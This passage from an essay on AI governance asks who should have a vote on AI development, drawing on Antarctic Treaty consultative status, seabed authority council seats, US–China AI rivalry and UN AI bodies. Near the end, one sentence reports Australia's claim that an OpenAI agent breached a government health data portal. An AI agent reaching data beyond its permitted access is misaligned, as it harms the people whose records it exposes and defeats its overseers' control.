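Some decisions about AI could meet that condition, such as when the countries that own a data centre vote on whether to replace its cooling system. If the same countries vote on whether to release a dangerous AI system, they are in the same position as the Tulare directors who voted on the flood.

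Stewart's version of the condition is too weak for decisions of that kind, because it compares one typical voter with one typical outsider and ignores how many outsiders there are. Suppose releasing a system would add the same one percentage point of risk as in the earlier example, at a cost of $100,000 per person, and a thousand investors would each lose $1 million if it were not released. Each investor would have up to ten times as much at stake as a bystander, so Stewart's test might allow a vote by the investors alone. But the investors' stakes total $1 billion, while the risk to 8 billion people totals $800 trillion.

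The judges also looked at each district's main purpose and treated its other activities as incidental. An AI company could likewise say that its business is selling software and that any danger to the public is incidental. Asking who each decision would hurt avoids this problem, because the answer doesn't depend on how the company describes itself.

A developer might try to meet the condition by promising to pay for any harm it causes. This could work for limited damage, such as a hospital's lost records, if the developer has the money and the victims can prove who was responsible. But a company worth $1 trillion could pay for at most 100,000 deaths at $10 million each. In a much larger disaster, other people would bear most of the loss, whatever the company had promised.

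Justice Lewis Powell agreed with Stewart but relied on a different safeguard, the Arizona legislature, which could change the district's voting rules and was elected by all the state's citizens on equal terms. The legislature had recently added four directors whom landowners elected with one vote each, regardless of acreage. White thought this control too indirect to make up for having no vote in the district itself. It would be even weaker for AI, because a tenant in Nairobi can't vote for Congress the way a Phoenix tenant could vote for the legislature that controlled the water district.

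## Antarctica and the deep seabed: seats for states that do the work

The Tulare landowners got votes because they owned land, and countries in MacAskill's project would get most of theirs by buying equity. But a country can earn a vote on how Antarctica is run by doing scientific research there, and countries that invest in deep-sea mining have reserved seats on the council that regulates it. These are among the best precedents for giving a developer more influence over AI because it does the work.

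### A vote for as long as the research lasts

Twelve countries signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959, and all of them had recently done research on the continent. Any member of the United Nations can join, but under Article IX(2), a country that joined later may take part in decisions only while it shows its interest in Antarctica by carrying out "substantial scientific research activity" there, such as setting up a research station or sending an expedition. The twelve founders keep that right even if they stop doing research.

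The Antarctic Treaty now has 58 parties. Ferrada (2026), in *The 2026 Deadlock Over Consultative Status Under the Antarctic Treaty*, counts 29 Consultative Parties, the states that can make decisions. They are the founders and 17 states that gained that status later. The other 29 parties may attend the annual meetings but have no vote. The meetings decide by consensus, so each Consultative Party has a veto in practice.

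An applicant must have done enough research and accepted the treaty's Environmental Protocol, a later agreement that protects the continent. Then every Consultative Party must agree to admit it. The treaty doesn't define how much research is enough, but according to Ferrada, the members look for a stable national programme, published results, ships or other logistics, and cooperation with other countries.

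Belarus applied for consultative status in 2019 and Canada in 2021. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Belarus's support for Russia made its admission very difficult, because Ukraine is a Consultative Party. Russia and China questioned whether Canada had done enough research in Antarctica. The two applications were formally separate, but Ferrada argues that opposition to one made opposition to the other more likely.

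The members considered Canada's and Belarus's applications again at Hiroshima in May 2026, along with one from Türkiye. Japan, the host, urged them to treat each on its merits. Russia objected that Canada had no dedicated Antarctic infrastructure and no fully developed national programme. Other members worried that Belarus's research was hard to find and that it cooperated with few countries besides Russia. The *Host Country Communiqué* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, 2026) records that the meeting reached no consensus on any of the three applications. The applicants can try again in 2027.

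Russia may have a point about Canada, since the treaty requires substantial research and Canada has no station. But expeditions also count, and a country with a veto doesn't have to prove that its scientific objection is its real reason. Outsiders can't easily check either. Daily Maverick's *Japan repeats transparency fiction at global thermostat Antarctic Treaty Consultative Meeting* (2026) criticizes hosts for streaming at most the 20 or 30 minutes of ceremonial speeches, when the rules require a public opening session that usually lasts two or three hours.

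### What the research earns

A state could be given a vote because it has contributed, because its work shows competence, or because it has a stake. A contribution is what a party has done for others, and a stake is what it could itself gain or lose. The two are easy to confuse because those who contribute a lot often have a lot to lose. But a rich country could pay for a great deal of Antarctic science and be barely affected if the treaty collapsed.

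The rule doesn't closely follow what countries have at stake, although the treaty's word "interest" suggests a stake. If a country's companies run cruises to Antarctica but it does no research there, it has no vote on limiting tourism, even though a limit would cost those companies a lot of money. A low-lying island country is a harder case, because it could disappear if enough Antarctic ice melts. But the treaty meetings don't control the world's greenhouse gas emissions, so the country has less at stake in most of them than it first appears.

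Competence explains the rule better, though not completely. People who work on the ice know things that others don't, and their knowledge goes out of date, which would be a reason to end the vote when the research ends. But a country whose scientists studied Antarctica by satellite might know a great deal and still fail to qualify, and the founders' permanent votes don't depend on current knowledge. Seven of the founders claim parts of the continent, according to a background note by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan, so their votes may partly have been a way to secure their cooperation.

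The rule also fits the idea that contribution earns a say. The treaty requires countries to make their scientific results freely available as far as they can, so an expedition benefits people who didn't pay for it. Those people may owe something in return, and a vote that lasts as long as the research would be rather like a wage. The vote also gives countries a reason to do more science.

Votes are a more fitting reward for this work than money or gratitude, because most decisions at the meetings concern what people may do in Antarctica, and the countries with stations and expeditions have to carry them out. A country that must redesign its station to meet a new waste rule, for example, has a good claim to help write that rule. The Antarctic system therefore matches votes to burdens better than the Tulare flood vote did.

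A veto is a much larger reward than a seat, though. At the Antarctic Treaty meeting in Hiroshima, an overwhelming majority wanted to make the emperor penguin a specially protected species because shrinking sea ice threatens it. According to Jiji Press' *Antarctic Treaty Meeting in Hiroshima Fails to Reach Accord*, the proposal failed because China and Russia opposed it. Both countries do substantial research in Antarctica, but that doesn't explain why either should be able to overrule nearly all the other states that do research there.

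### Malaysia's objection

In 1982, Malaysia's prime minister, Mahathir Mohamad, challenged the whole arrangement at the United Nations General Assembly, saying that uninhabited lands such as Antarctica belonged to the international community. Only fourteen countries could make decisions about Antarctica at the time, and they had begun negotiating rules for mining there. In 1983, Malaysia and Antigua and Barbuda got Antarctica onto the Assembly's agenda.

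The critics objected that a small group of countries was governing a place that should belong to everyone. Poor countries could join the treaty but could not afford the research that would give them a vote. The critics also objected that the group included South Africa's apartheid government.

The members replied that the treaty was open to every country in the United Nations, had kept Antarctica peaceful, and benefited people everywhere. They warned that replacing it could revive old territorial disputes. From 1985, most of them refused to take part in the Assembly's votes on Antarctica. But they had admitted Brazil and India as decision-makers in 1983, and they admitted China and Uruguay in 1985. India and China alone had more than a third of the world's population, so the group became harder to call a small club of rich countries.

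The dispute faded in the 1990s. In 1991 the members agreed to ban mining in Antarctica, which left much less wealth to argue about. Apartheid ended in South Africa in 1994, and that year the Assembly went back to adopting its Antarctic resolution without a vote. The Assembly last discussed the question in 2005. Malaysia joined the treaty in 2011 and still has no vote on Antarctic decisions.

The members' reply about openness was weak, because an election open to anyone who buys a research ship would exclude most people, even if nobody intended that. Their reply about results was stronger, because Malaysians could read the science for free and nobody was testing weapons in Antarctica or mining it. The mining ban mattered because it removed the decision-makers' most obvious way to enrich themselves at everyone else's expense. If they had opened the continent to mining and kept the profits,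 Malaysia would have lost much more by being excluded.

### Four seats for investors

The International Seabed Authority's main job is to regulate mining on the ocean floor beyond national waters. The 1982 United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea calls this seabed and its minerals the common heritage of mankind. Industrial countries disliked the convention's mining terms. By July 1994, 61 states had ratified it, almost all of them developing countries, according to the European Commission's *Communication from the Commission to the Council* (1994).

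Later that month, the UN General Assembly adopted an agreement that changed the terms to persuade the industrial countries to join. It divides the 36 seats on the Authority's Council as follows.

| Group | Seats | Who qualifies |
|---|---|---|
| Consumers | 4 | States with more than 2% of world consumption or net imports of the metals |
| Investors | 4 | States among the eight that have invested most in seabed mining |
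| Exporters | 4 | Major net exporters of the same metals from mines on their own territory, including at least two developing states that depend on them |
| Developing states | 6 | States with special interests, such as islands, landlocked states and those with large populations |
| Regions | 18 | States chosen to give each part of the world a fair share of the whole Council |

Most of these groups have a recognisable stake. A country that exports cobalt could lose income if seabed mining lowered the price, and a country that imports it could gain. But a larger stake doesn't bring more votes. China accounted for about 51% of world consumption of the four main metals between 2020 and 2024, and Japan for 2.3%, yet either would get one vote. An investor that already has a seat gains no extra votes by doubling its investment, whereas a member of Intelsat gained votes as its share of the capital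 rose. Giving each seat a single vote reduces the temptation to spend money just to gain power.

The investors' four seats are 11% of the total. When the Council can't reach consensus, most decisions of substance need two thirds of the votes. If everyone votes, that is 24, so the investors need the support of at least 20 other members. A decision also fails if a majority of any one chamber opposes it. The consumers, investors and exporters each form a chamber, and the developing states from the Council's other two groups form a fourth. Three investor states can therefore block a decision that the other 33 members want, and three exporters can block one that the investors want.

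However, once the Authority's Legal and Technical Commission, a body of experts, has recommended a mining project, the Council must approve it unless two thirds of the members, including a majority in every chamber, vote to reject it. Suppose 34 of the 36 members vote to reject a mine and two investor states support it. The investors' chamber is split two against two, so it has no majority for rejection and the mine goes ahead. If the Council doesn't decide within 60 days, the project is normally approved.

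So the chambers generally limit what investors can do but help them with the decisions they care about most. Two exporters or two consumers could also save a new mine in this way, but exporters have less reason to, because it would compete with their own. Other states have to rely on the Commission not to recommend a bad project.

It is also unclear whether today's investor seats reflect today's investments. The International Seabed Authority (2026) still uses a 1995 list of 18 eligible states. In November 2025, its Secretary-General asked the member states on the list for new information, but only three replied, so the list stayed the same. In 1995, the states themselves agreed that the eight largest investors were China, France, Germany, India, Japan, the Netherlands, Russia and the United States. In July 2026, the International Seabed Authority (2026) gave investor seats to France, Germany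 and South Korea, although South Korea wasn't one of the eight. France and Germany will each lend their seat to the Netherlands for a year, although the Netherlands has no contract with the Authority and doesn't sponsor a company that has one.

The list doesn't show whether South Korea has invested enough since 1995 to deserve its place, or whether Dutch companies have put money into other countries' projects. If the seats are a reward for contribution, the Authority should find out who has contributed. The seats are even weaker evidence of competence, since a country can spend a great deal on mining without learning much about how mining affects the ocean floor.

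### When an investor can leave

The 1994 agreement also reserved a seat for the United States among the consumers by guaranteeing one to the country that had the largest economy when the convention came into force. Italy would still give up its seat in that group if the United States joined. The United States was a provisional member until 1998 but never became a full one.

Instead, it claims that its citizens may mine the international seabed as a freedom of the high seas, and it issues licences under its own law of 1980. The Metals Company, a Canadian firm that had been working through the Authority, switched to this route in early 2025. Investing News Network's *NOAA Approves TMC's Second Deep-Sea Mining License* (2026) explains that talks at the Authority had stalled and its rules for commercial mining were unfinished. The Council must adopt those rules by consensus, so a few determined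 states can hold them up.

The American agency in charge is the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). In January 2026 it began letting companies apply for exploration and commercial mining together. The Metals Company expected the change to save time, according to its *TMC Welcomes NOAA Rule Modernizing Deep-Seabed Mining Permits for U.S. Companies* (2026). In April, NOAA found that the company's combined application met the law's requirements, and in May it certified a second application, for exploration elsewhere. Certification allows the environmental review to begin but doesn't give the company a licence.

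Conservation groups sued on 30 September. The Center for Biological Diversity's *Lawsuit Challenges Trump Administration Greenlighting of International Deep-Sea Mining Exploration Permit* (2026) says NOAA certified an exploration application without letting the public see any of the relevant documents, including studies of the likely effects.

By early November 2026, the company still had no permit to mine. It announced on 9 November that it expected NOAA to decide on its exploration licence and mining permit by mid-December, and its shares rose 13% that morning, according to Marine Technology News' *The Metals Company Hopes for US Seabed Mining Permit Decision Next Month* (2026). NOAA's own public timetable allowed more time. Van Dyke's *NOAA Commits to First Deep-Sea Mining Certification Within Two Months* reports that an official promised at an industry conference that the first mining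 permit would come within twelve months.

Other companies have followed, and they are most interested in the Clarion-Clipperton Zone, a stretch of the Pacific between Mexico and Hawaii where metal-rich lumps lie on the seabed. An analysis by the news site Mongabay, published in The Maritime Executive as *US Deep-Sea Mining Claim Areas Rival ISA Licenses in Size*, found that companies had sought or obtained American rights to an area about half as large as the one the Authority has set aside for mining there. Most had applied in the previous year and a half, whereas the Authority has been issuing exploration licences for 25 years. Some claims overlap areas that the Authority has already licensed to others or reserved partly to benefit developing countries.

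The Authority's members have responded mostly with statements and discussion. In July they reaffirmed that it alone may regulate mining in international waters, and they discussed asking an international tribunal for an opinion, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–31 July 2026* (2026). But in *Deep sea mining moratorium support surges to 46 countries* (2026), Greenpeace International criticises the Council for extending an exploration contract for a subsidiary of The Metals Company at the same session. The company can therefore stay in the Authority's system while it seeks better terms elsewhere.

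This case suggests that offering investors a larger say won't always secure their cooperation. The 1994 agreement gave them considerable power to protect their mines, and most industrial countries then joined, but the United States, the country most able to act alone, stayed out. The case is imperfect evidence of what happens when an investor dislikes its share of power, because the company complained mainly about delay and the United States had turned down a seat rather than lost a vote. Still, anyone who would give the United States 52% of the votes on AGI to keep it in a treaty should worry that it might take the concession and leave anyway.

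Whether an investor may go ahead alone depends on who owns the seabed. If the minerals are like fish on the high seas, they belong to whoever collects them. If they belong to everyone, a mining company's spending on equipment shows that it is able to mine but gives it no right to the minerals.

### When the work itself is dangerous

Antarctic research is a good way to earn a say partly because it does little harm. Stations can spill fuel and disturb wildlife, but *The Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* requires countries to plan their activities with enough information to assess the likely effects beforehand. The country doing the research also bears most of the costs, even though most of the benefits go to other people.

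Deep-sea mining is different because it could permanently destroy habitats. Nobody has yet mined the seabed on a commercial scale, so the extent of the damage is uncertain. Mining may also benefit the world by making batteries cheaper, but customers pay the miners for that when they buy the metal.

AI training can differ even more from Antarctic research, because it can leave people outside the company worse off overall. Suppose a new system gives its users benefits worth 100 and exposes other people to risks worth 60. If the users pay 70 for it, they gain 30, but outsiders as a whole, including the users, lose 30. They owe the company nothing for its contribution, however hard its engineers worked. If the users paid only 20, outsiders would gain 20 overall, and the company could reasonably say it had done them a service. Even then, the people at risk might not be the ones who benefit, and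 helping one group doesn't entitle the company to endanger another.

The closest equivalent to Antarctic science in AI is safety research that anyone can read and use. A treaty on AI could give a country a vote on testing standards for as long as it published substantial research of this kind. The rule would reward countries for contributing and require them to keep their knowledge up to date. A country could also qualify without training a frontier model, so it would not have to add to the danger to have a say about it.

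Such a rule would need some changes to avoid Antarctica's problems. An independent panel could judge the research, so that rivals could not block an applicant over an unrelated war. Founders would have to keep qualifying like everyone else, and rich countries could help poor ones pay for laboratories. But many countries would still do no substantial research, and their citizens would be just as exposed to a catastrophe. Malaysia's objection would be much stronger than in the 1980s, because its people could live safely without a vote on Antarctic research stations but might not survive a mistake about AI. A vote earned through research should therefore cover how to test a system, but not whether the world should accept the risk of building it.

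## States: the claim from security and leadership in AI

Governments that lead in AI argue that they should have a larger say over its development because a rival could overtake them and they can't be safe unless they set their own pace. They seldom base this claim on the research they have published.

The United States has been the most explicit. At the UN Security Council in September 2025, Michael Kratsios, the White House's head of science and technology policy, said his government totally rejected "all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control and global governance of AI" (NBC News, *U.S. rejects international AI oversight at U.N. General Assembly*). Digital Watch's *UNGA 80, US rejects a centralised AI rulebook* adds that Washington wanted countries to keep control of their own AI policies. Kratsios repeated the rejection at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026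 (AFP, *US 'totally' rejects global AI governance*, 2026). He offered other governments "real AI sovereignty" instead, which New India Abroad's *US rejects global AI governance, pushes sovereign stack at Delhi summit* (2026) describes as a model built on American technology. A country that accepted could decide how its hospitals use an American system, but would gain no say in how Americans train future ones.

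The Trump administration had set out this position in its AI Action Plan of July 2025. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026) quotes the plan's support for "likeminded nations working together" and its criticism that too many international efforts have favoured burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct. According to *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, from the American think tank CSIS, the plan also aims to counter Chinese influence in international governance bodies.

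American officials base their claim on sovereignty and competition. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* records that the American delegate objected "with sovereignty in mind" when the General Assembly voted in February 2026 on the members of a scientific panel on AI. She said the UN should not try to regulate technologies that "will determine economic and strategic competition in the twenty-first century". Sovereignty is a good reason for a country to control matters that hardly affect others, such as its own schools. But when a danger crosses borders, the other countries exposed to it, such as Kenya, are sovereign too, so sovereignty is a poor reason for one country to keep sole control of it.

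China says more countries should take part. At the same meeting, Uruguay, speaking for China and the Group of 77, a bloc of developing countries, asked for frameworks that guarantee developing countries "fair inclusion" in AI governance. China's own delegate wanted the panel to reflect the needs of countries at different stages of development. In July 2025 the Chinese premier, Li Qiang, had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation.

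But China also wants to lead, and in 2017 its government set the goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. CSIS argues that the Chinese Communist Party sees governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power. CSIS may be right, and wider participation could still be a good idea. China gives up little, though, by supporting a panel that has no power over Chinese companies.

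### The argument from a rival's lead

Officials rarely spell out the security argument, but it runs roughly as follows:

1. A country with a large enough lead in AI could gain a decisive advantage, such as the ability to disable another country's defences before it can respond.
2. If we slow down, our rival may get that lead.
3. We are more exposed to this than anyone else, because we are the rival's main target.
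4. So we must decide our own pace.

Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, said in November 2026 that American AI companies needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). President Trump has used the same concern against regulation at home. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership.

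Nobody knows whether AI could give one country a decisive advantage. Rivals might copy the leader's methods within months, and nuclear missiles on submarines would be hard to disable even with far better software. But a government doesn't have to be certain that a rival could gain such an advantage to take the danger seriously.

The United States' claim to be the most exposed is weaker. It may be China's main target, but it is also among the countries best able to defend themselves. A country with a decisive advantage in AI could coerce any other, and those without nuclear weapons or AI companies would find it hardest to resist.

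Even if the United States and China are the most exposed, their stakes partly cancel out. Suppose the world voted on whether the United States may speed up its AI development, with votes in proportion to stakes. If speeding up made Americans 10 units safer from China and made the Chinese 10 units less safe from America, the two countries would cast equal numbers of votes on opposite sides. Everyone else would then decide the outcome, even if their stakes were much smaller.

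Governments also tend to treat security and leadership as one interest. Suppose Americans would be reasonably safe if the United States and China were equally advanced in AI, and would gain more influence over everyone else if the United States led. Other people should accept the need for safety, but not the wish for more influence, as a reason to give the United States extra votes on AI. A wish to dominate China is no better a reason than a wish to avoid business competition.

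### How protection creates exposure

A state that builds weapons to protect itself often frightens its neighbour, which then builds more of its own. Both may end up less safe, although neither wanted to attack. The political scientist John Herz named this the security dilemma in 1950. Another political scientist, Robert Jervis, later argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when states can't tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI seems to fit the second condition well, since a model that finds weaknesses in software can help its owner repair or exploit them.

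The dilemma makes it possible, in principle, to separate the exposure a state created from the exposure it would have had anyway. Suppose China would build 5 units of AI capability if America built none, and adds half a unit for every unit America builds. If America builds 10 units, China will also build 10, so America will have created half of its own exposure.

China could say the same about America. If both follow this rule, each settles at 10, because 10 is 5 plus half of 10. If each reacted half as strongly, adding only a quarter of a unit for each unit the other has, both would settle at about 6.7. They would still be level, but the rest of the world would face the dangers of about 13 units instead of 20.

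Real exposure is much harder to divide up. China set its goal for 2030 five years before the United States introduced broad controls on advanced chips in 2022, so its ambition can't be just a reaction to those controls, though some of its later actions may be. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of the Nvidia H200 chips they were allowed to buy because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought China was probably many years behind. If it catches up, the controls will have helped to produce the independent rival that Americans fear, although China might have wanted its own chips anyway.

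Another round began on 16 November 2026, when the United States tightened its controls to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures the next day. An obvious one was to resume its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, because the ban's suspension was due to expire later that month, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. If China cut off these minerals in response, the United States would have caused part of its own exposure.

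The dispute has also affected other countries. Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that the American rule requires licences for shipments of the chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, but exempts companies headquartered in the United States. A Malaysian firm may therefore have to wait for a licence because of a rivalry it did not start.

If states earned extra votes for exposure they created themselves, governments would gain power by frightening their rivals. The same problem arises with the developer that borrows before a vote. This is a reason to discount the exposure a state created by provoking a rival, even if it had good reasons to build up and no wish to threaten anyone.

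### If one side stops alone

The leading states can reasonably reply that neither the United States nor China can choose whether the other has an AI programme. If one stopped while the other continued, it might still face the danger from the other's systems, and it would have given up its means of defence.

Suppose, for illustration, that two countries each have an AI programme that adds one percentage point to everyone's risk of death. Suppose too that a country that stopped alone would be dominated by the other, and that its people think this is as bad as another 1.5 points of risk.

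| Cost per person, in points of risk | Americans | Chinese | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both continue | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Only the United States stops | 2.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Only China stops | 1 | 2.5 | 1 |
| Both stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If China is going to continue, Americans are better off continuing too, because they would lose 2 points rather than 2.5. The Chinese can reason the same way about America. Yet people in both countries would be much better off if both stopped, so this reasoning is a strong argument for negotiating a joint halt. Each country would need to be able to check that the other was complying, especially if the other were tempted to cheat. If leading alone brought benefits worth 1.5 points, for example, a country that broke the agreement would end up half a point better off than under a joint halt.

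Everyone else would gain if either country stopped. If the United States stopped alone, 340 million Americans would each be half a point worse off, equivalent to 1.7 million deaths. About 6.3 billion people outside both countries would each be one point safer, or 63 million fewer expected deaths. Under the proportionality principle, the United States should therefore stop, even before counting the effects on people in China.

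Many people will think that asks too much of Americans. The woman in Berndt Rasmussen's example could refuse to marry her suitor even if he had more at stake, and a nation could likewise say that it may refuse foreign domination whatever others would gain. But her refusal doesn't endanger anyone's life, whereas the nation here protects its independence by exposing billions of people to a risk of death, and they could appeal to autonomy too.

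The numbers might also be wrong. If China's programme became twice as dangerous without American competition, outsiders would face two points of risk either way and would have no stake in whether America stopped. Some would also fear Chinese domination themselves. But a country with no rival close behind might go more slowly and carefully, and outsiders would then gain even more from one side stopping.

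A legislature could halt rival companies all at once, but none has authority over both the United States and China, so the two countries would have to stop by agreement. The United States can reasonably doubt that a UN body could enforce a halt on China, and it may prefer to negotiate directly. But a state that says it can't stop alone has a duty to look for ways to halt jointly with others.

### What the UN offers everyone else

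In September 2024, UN members agreed to create two bodies on AI, and on 26 August 2025 the General Assembly adopted their terms of reference without a vote. The first, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, has 40 members. Under the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), it must produce one report a year that is "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", so it can describe a danger but can't tell a government what to do about it. The panel presents this report to the second body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, according to CADE's *UNGA adopts terms of reference for AI Scientific Panel and Global Dialogue*. The Dialogue is a yearly meeting where governments and others discuss AI governance.

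The United States did not block these terms in 2025 but called for a recorded vote on the panel's members the following February. The Assembly appointed them by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and 72 of the UN's 193 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to the Russian nominee's ties to Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". Neither body can give orders, but she may have worried that their advice would shape later rules.

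The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm* (Donmez, 2026) reports that more than 4,000 people attended, including representatives from 170 countries, and that the next Dialogue will be in New York in 2027. A week earlier the panel had published a preliminary report warning that current safeguards could not keep pace with AI's growing capabilities.

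UN Secretary-General António Guterres said that the Dialogue "gives every country a seat at the table", as IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports. The UN's own announcement, carried in EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026), observes that the countries most exposed to AI's consequences have had the least say in its governance, and claims that the Dialogue corrects this. But taking part in the Dialogue does not give a country a say over AI, because the Dialogue makes no binding decisions. It also deals only with civilian AI, although states' fear of one another is largely about military power.

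Consultation can still be useful for showing how governments' priorities differ from those of other groups. In the roughly 1,500 written submissions before the meeting, governments were the only group to put building countries' own AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. A government that speaks for people at risk may therefore want something different from what those people want. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) reports that the meeting ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system, which leaves open who would decide what.

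### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held a first dialogue on AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington, the two governments announced a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are almost identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for it.

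Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, and that the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks. This admission is important because if American models can endanger people in China, they can also endanger people in Brazil.

The incident channel would be modest even if it worked well. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA (*US, China plan AI incident channel*) that each country would first need to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected it to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. In mid-November, the governments had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would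 follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks mentioned this agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* reports that neither government has explained how anyone would check compliance. China's account promised more cooperation on AI but reported no breakthrough. It is unclear whether the talks counted as the round of dialogue that the two governments had promised for November.

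Chris McGuire, a former American national security official, thought the limited results in September might be close to the most the United States and China could achieve. He said China is behind but believes it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Even so, an agreement to keep humans in charge of military attacks would make everyone safer if both sides honoured it.

Other countries gain from such an agreement but have no part in making it. Nothing the two governments have announced would require them to warn anyone else, even after an incident like the one in which Australia says an OpenAI agent breached a government health data portal.

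### Bargaining power and legitimate interests

Less powerful states have mostly asked for inclusion in general terms. Besides Uruguay's appeal on behalf of the Group of 77 and China, Iran told the General Assembly that "the voice of developing countries must be heard". Spain, speaking also for Costa Rica, said that AI needs forms of governance that no state can build alone. None of these statements included a request for a particular share of the votes or a veto over a particular decision. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, suggested that groups of countries could act together without waiting for all 193 members, as they have on climate change. Acting together could help them protect their own citizens from harmful products, but it wouldn't stop a training run in the United States or China.

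Christiano (2024), in *Markets, Fairness, and the All-Affected Principle*, uses the proportionality principle to explain what a fair agreement between unequal states would look like. He counts only legitimate stakes, which he says depend mainly on what would happen without an agreement. In his example of climate change, the average Bangladeshi has much more to lose than the average American if talks fail, so Bangladesh should have more say over the terms, leaving aside the difference in population.

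Actual bargaining tends to produce the opposite result, because a party that can easily do without an agreement can threaten to walk away, while one that badly needs it has to accept what it can get. Christiano sees the same pattern in employment, where the worker depends on the wage more than the employer depends on that worker.

Suppose a leading state and a poor one could make an agreement on AI with benefits worth 20 in total, which they can divide however they like. Without it, the leading state would still have 8 and the poor one would have nothing. A standard model by the mathematician John Nash gives each side what it would have had anyway plus half of the remaining 12, so the leading state gets 14 and the poor one gets 6.

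Now suppose the leading state speeds up its AI programme, so that the poor one would be at −4 without an agreement. Agreeing would then gain the two states 16 units in total, and each side gets half of that gain. The leading state ends up with 16 and the poor one with 4, so the leading state has improved its terms by putting the other in danger. On Christiano's principle, the greater danger would entitle the poor state to more power over the agreement.

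His test also creates a problem for the claim from security. If the United States were the country most exposed to an unrestrained race, it would lose the most without an agreement and would be unusually keen to get one. Yet it rejects the UN's efforts, and Trump told other leaders in Shenzhen that America opposes "any form of globalist regulation". Perhaps it distrusts the UN and expects direct talks with China to work better. But a country that feels able to go without a wider agreement is probably less exposed than some of those asking for one.

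Christiano opposes putting an international government in charge of AI because he thinks any serious centralisation of world politics in the near future would probably lead to tyranny, a worry he shares with the Trump administration. He wants fairer bargaining between states instead, and two of his remedies for workers could be adapted. Just as welfare payments make it easier for workers to turn down bad jobs, help with cyber defences could make a poor country less desperate for an agreement. Countries that supply minerals, chip-making machines or sites for data centres could also bargain together, as workers do in a union, to make their terms harder to refuse.

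The Netherlands shows how much bargaining power such supplies can bring. Its foreign minister has rejected an American bill that would restrict sales of chip-making equipment to China, saying that export controls are for the Netherlands to decide. He and China issued a joint statement supporting a UN role in governing military AI, according to El Balad's *الصين وهولندا تتفقان على تعزيز التعاون الدولي لتنظيم الاستخدام العسكري للذكاء الاصطناعي*. A coalition would help countries with nothing to withhold, such as Kenya, only if countries like the Netherlands also bargained on their behalf.

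### What exposure justifies

A state that fears a rival has a right to protect itself, for example by repairing its software, defending its power grid and studying what the rival's AI systems can do. It keeps this right even if it provoked the rival, just as a man who starts a quarrel may still lock his door. Most of these measures endanger nobody else, so other countries have little reason to demand a say in them.

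Exposure is also a good reason for a seat in negotiations. The United States and China could do each other enormous harm, and no agreement to slow down would work without them. But exposure also justifies seats for countries that an accident in either programme could harm. Groups of countries could choose representatives, so not every country would need to attend every meeting. On Christiano's view, larger populations would have a claim to more votes, because he counts the interests of people, not governments.

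A rivalry between two states doesn't give them authority over risks to third countries. Suppose two feuding neighbours in a row of terraced houses each keep explosives in the cellar to deter the other. Each has a reason not to give up his explosives first, and both must take part in any settlement. But the explosives could destroy the whole row, and the feud doesn't entitle the two men to decide how much danger the other families live with. Some families may welcome one man's protection, as Japan and South Korea welcome America's, and they can accept the risk for themselves but not for the other families.

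The two men might be right that neither can safely disarm today. If so, they are asking the other families to excuse them for a while, and the families could fairly expect warnings about accidents and a serious effort to end the feud. The excuse lasts only as long as the emergency, and it is weaker for a man who helped cause it.

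## Argentina's plea of necessity: states that helped cause their own emergency

Under the plea of necessity in international law, a state can escape responsibility for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. It can't use the plea if it contributed substantially to the emergency. This limit matters for a government that claims an emergency because of an AI race it helped to start. But the rule covers when a state is excused for breaking an obligation, so using it to decide who should have a say over AI is an argument from analogy.

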